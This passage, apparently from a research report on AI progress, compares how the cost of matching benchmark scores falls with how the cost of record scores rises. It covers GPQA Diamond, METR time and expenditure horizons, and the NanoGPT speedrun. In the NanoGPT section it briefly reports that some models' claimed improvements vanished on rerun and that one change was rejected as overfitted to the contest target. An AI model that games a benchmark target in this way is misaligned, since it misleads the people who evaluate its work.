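Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tracks how far AI agents get through simulated attacks as they use more tokens. In a passage that METR quotes, they report that newer models progress faster at the start, a sign of efficiency, and that some continue to make progress where others stall, which they attribute to deeper specialist skill.

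A curve can level off for different reasons, though. On a 32-step attack exercise, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off within the budget. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Market prices are also evidence against a uniform shift. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7x, which is hard to reconcile with a single *k*. Price floors and the age of the scores may explain part of that difference, but they can't explain why newer flagship models solve tasks that older ones failed even when using millions of tokens.

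The usual alternative, the score at a fixed budget, has a related weakness. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising agents' budget limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move. If newer models make better use of large budgets, a test with a small budget will miss part of their advantage.

### Record scores cost more

Setting a new record score is getting more expensive, even as the cost of matching an old one falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model available rose between 3x and 18x a year, depending on whether the benchmark was GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified or the AIME mathematics problems.

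The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did.

The two trends determine how far a buyer with a constant budget falls behind the frontier. Suppose that the cost of a fixed score falls 5.3x a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, and that record costs rise 3x a year. A record set a year from now would then take about eight months to fall to the cost of today's record. If record costs rise 18x a year, it would take 21 months. The delay grows by the same amount every year, so the buyer moves through the sequence of records at 60% of the frontier's pace if record costs rise 3x a year and at 37% if they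 rise 18x. The delay would be shorter if the cost of a score falls fastest when the score is new, as Roodman and Bye found.

Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar figure by another route. They regress the logit of the GPQA Diamond score on the date, then add the cost of the run to the regression:

| Models | Number of observations | Gain in logit per year | Gain per year with cost held constant |
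|---|---|---|---|
| On the price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Record-setting only | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For models on the price-performance frontier, controlling for cost roughly halves the annual gain in the logit of the benchmark score. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year without the control and to 66% with it. The two annual gains differ by 0.62 in the logit. Since a tenfold increase in cost goes with a gain of 0.57, that difference corresponds to costs rising about twelvefold a year.

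This correlation across 53 observations doesn't prove that higher spending caused half the progress. Costly models also tended to be larger, reason at length, and were often trained differently. Spending twelve times as much on an old model would not necessarily have produced the same gain.

Among record-setting models the trend doesn't change at all, but this result is much weaker evidence. Date alone explains 97% of the variation in the seven scores, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. The sample also contains no cheap models that fell short of a record. The result can't show what the best score would have been if developers had kept costs constant, so it doesn't contradict the result for the larger group.

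Spending mattered less on SWE-bench Verified and AIME than on GPQA Diamond. The scores of record-setting models rose 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME than those of price-performance frontier models with cost held constant, compared with 48% faster on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that programming and mathematics gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. But the record-setting samples for SWE-bench Verified and AIME have only five models each, too few to establish a difference between subjects.

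### Can buyers afford new performance?

If each record costs more than the last, the best models might become too expensive to use. Ord raised this worry about AI agents, using METR's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of running the model on such a task by the time horizon, which gives an hourly cost comparable to a wage.

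METR published a chart of time horizon against spending for several models. Ord found that a human software engineer cost $120 an hour on this chart, while the models at their most economical cost between $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (o3). Each model's hourly cost rose steeply as it approached its limit. Grok 4 went from $0.40 to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, a task of that length would cost $525 with o3, which would fail half the time, compared with $180 for a person.

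Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of o1, an expensive predecessor.

A later analysis of METR's data on individual tasks reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it compared the cost of tokens with the cost of a person's time on tasks that the model had solved and whose length was close to its time horizon. The best models did these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

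Most of the disagreement comes from how Ord's chart defines cost. Its horizontal axis shows the limit on spending per task, which is much higher than the typical cost. To reach its full horizon, a model has to solve some tasks much longer than that horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for them. Ord's method then divides that limit by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart, a horizon in that range requires a limit of over $10.

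The 3% figure is a better guide to what a company would pay on average, because a company pays for the tokens it uses and can stop an attempt that becomes too expensive. The figure is probably too low, since it includes only successful attempts and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised it for o1 and o3 but made little difference for most other models. If half of all attempts fail and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each success costs 6% of the human price, plus the cost of having someone check the work.

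The dispute also depends on what "more expensive" means. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons running costs rise. Models may take on larger tasks, or they may use more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. An agent that does a ten-hour task for $36 costs ten times as much to run as one that does a one-hour task for $3.60, but if human labour costs $120 an hour, both cost 3% of the human price.

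The questions on GPQA Diamond stay the same, so larger tasks can't explain the rising cost of records on it. The best models cost more to run on each question. A benchmark of fixed questions and a measure based on task length can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether progress is getting more expensive.

#### How long a high cost lasts

In another essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps models make use of longer outputs, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. He also argued that such training gives poor returns. On a chart that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times as much computation when running the model raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in training computation raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the larger gain would therefore take two 100-fold increases in training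 computation, or 10,000-fold in total.

In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that running costs can be high at first but argued that they don't stay high, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. Ord's cost comparisons covered only models that were the best available at release, so they left out later declines in the cost of the same performance. Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis and better training methods can steepen the curve.

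In Denain's example, an AI system can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If the cost fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would do the job for $2,000, the AI system would become cheaper after about 17 months, or after two years if the cost fell by a factor of 5 each year.

Denain's own caveat matters here. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and benchmarks may flatter them and so exaggerate the fall in cost.

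Ord and Denain disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Ord accepts that costs fall after a capability first appears, but he is concerned about how long that takes. The rate at which the cost of reaching a fixed score falls gives an estimate of that time, but only after some model has the capability.

### Comparing with human cost

A fixed-score cost of one cent means little without some idea of what the work is worth. One remedy is to divide the human cost of reaching the same score by the AI cost:

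human-relative cost = *x*ₕ(*s̄*) / *x*ₐ(*s̄*),

where *x*ₕ is what a person would have to spend, including wages, and *x*ₐ is what the AI system would. Despite the name, a higher figure means a cheaper AI system. If the system does a task for 3% of the human cost, the ratio is about 33.

If wages stay the same, this ratio rises as fast as the fixed-score cost falls, so it adds no information about the rate of progress. But it can be used to compare AI's cost relative to a human's across tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Erol and colleagues' expert costs $58 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.0004 at a score of 75%. If the expert does at least that well, the ratio is about 145,000, thousands of times higher than for the software tasks. Applying the GPQA figure to engineers would therefore greatly overstate how cheaply AI can replace them.

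The expenditure horizon, another way to compare people and AI agents, is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Agents tend to do better on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, but people keep finding improvements after agents stop, so they tend to do better on large budgets.

METR (2026) tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each contribution to calculate that a further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or 16 hours at $150 an hour.

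METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain, and rejected one change as too closely fitted to the contest's target.

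These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the assumed human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead, even though METR expects the order of models to be more reliable than the dollar figures. The human-relative cost is less sensitive to this assumption, because a 2.5-fold error in the human cost changes the ratio by the same factor.

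The human-relative cost also remains useful for longer. In this invented example, an early agent beats people only on small budgets and a later one beats them on every budget:

| Score | Cost for a person | Cost for the early agent | Cost for the later agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $100 | $5 | $1 |
| 70 | $300 | $200 | $10 |
| 80 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $100 |

The early agent's expenditure horizon lies between $300 and $1,000. At $300 the agent is slightly ahead of a person, but at $1,000 only the person reaches a score of 80. The later agent has no finite horizon, because a person isn't ahead at any budget in this range. An even better agent would have no finite horizon either, so the two couldn't be distinguished by their horizons. They could still be distinguished by human-relative cost, which for the later agent is 100 at a score of 60, 30 at 70 and 10 at 80, and would keep rising if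 the agent became cheaper.

Those three ratios differ because the agent's curve and the human curve have different shapes. METR notes that the ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is a uniform shift of the other. Calculating the ratio also requires a known human cost. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, but the ratio for that result can't be calculated because no one knows what it would have cost people to do the same.

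The NanoGPT results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's tests did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. By November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The expenditure horizon may soon stop being useful for tasks like these.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the frontier more directly than falling cost does, because it grows when models complete tasks that earlier models could not. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable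 answers.

Fixed-score costs happen to fall at a similar pace, halving every 3.2 months at 13x a year. But the two rates measure different changes. If costs had fallen since March 2025 without horizons growing, models would now do one-hour tasks very cheaply but still fail at most day-long ones. Longer horizons alone would let models do day-long tasks, but one-hour tasks would still cost what they did in 2025.

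Growth in horizons can also raise the cost of running the best models on a task without raising the cost per hour of human work replaced. If agents keep doing tasks at 3% of the human cost while the tasks become ten times longer each year, the cost of running an agent on a task at its horizon also rises tenfold a year.

Time horizons also have a ceiling problem, because METR can only measure them with tasks that some models still fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this happened to METR's earlier set of tasks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few tasks long enough to show the model's limit, and METR had often guessed how long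 those would take a person.

Errors in the human completion times affect the length of the time horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

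ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger experts. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend suggests.
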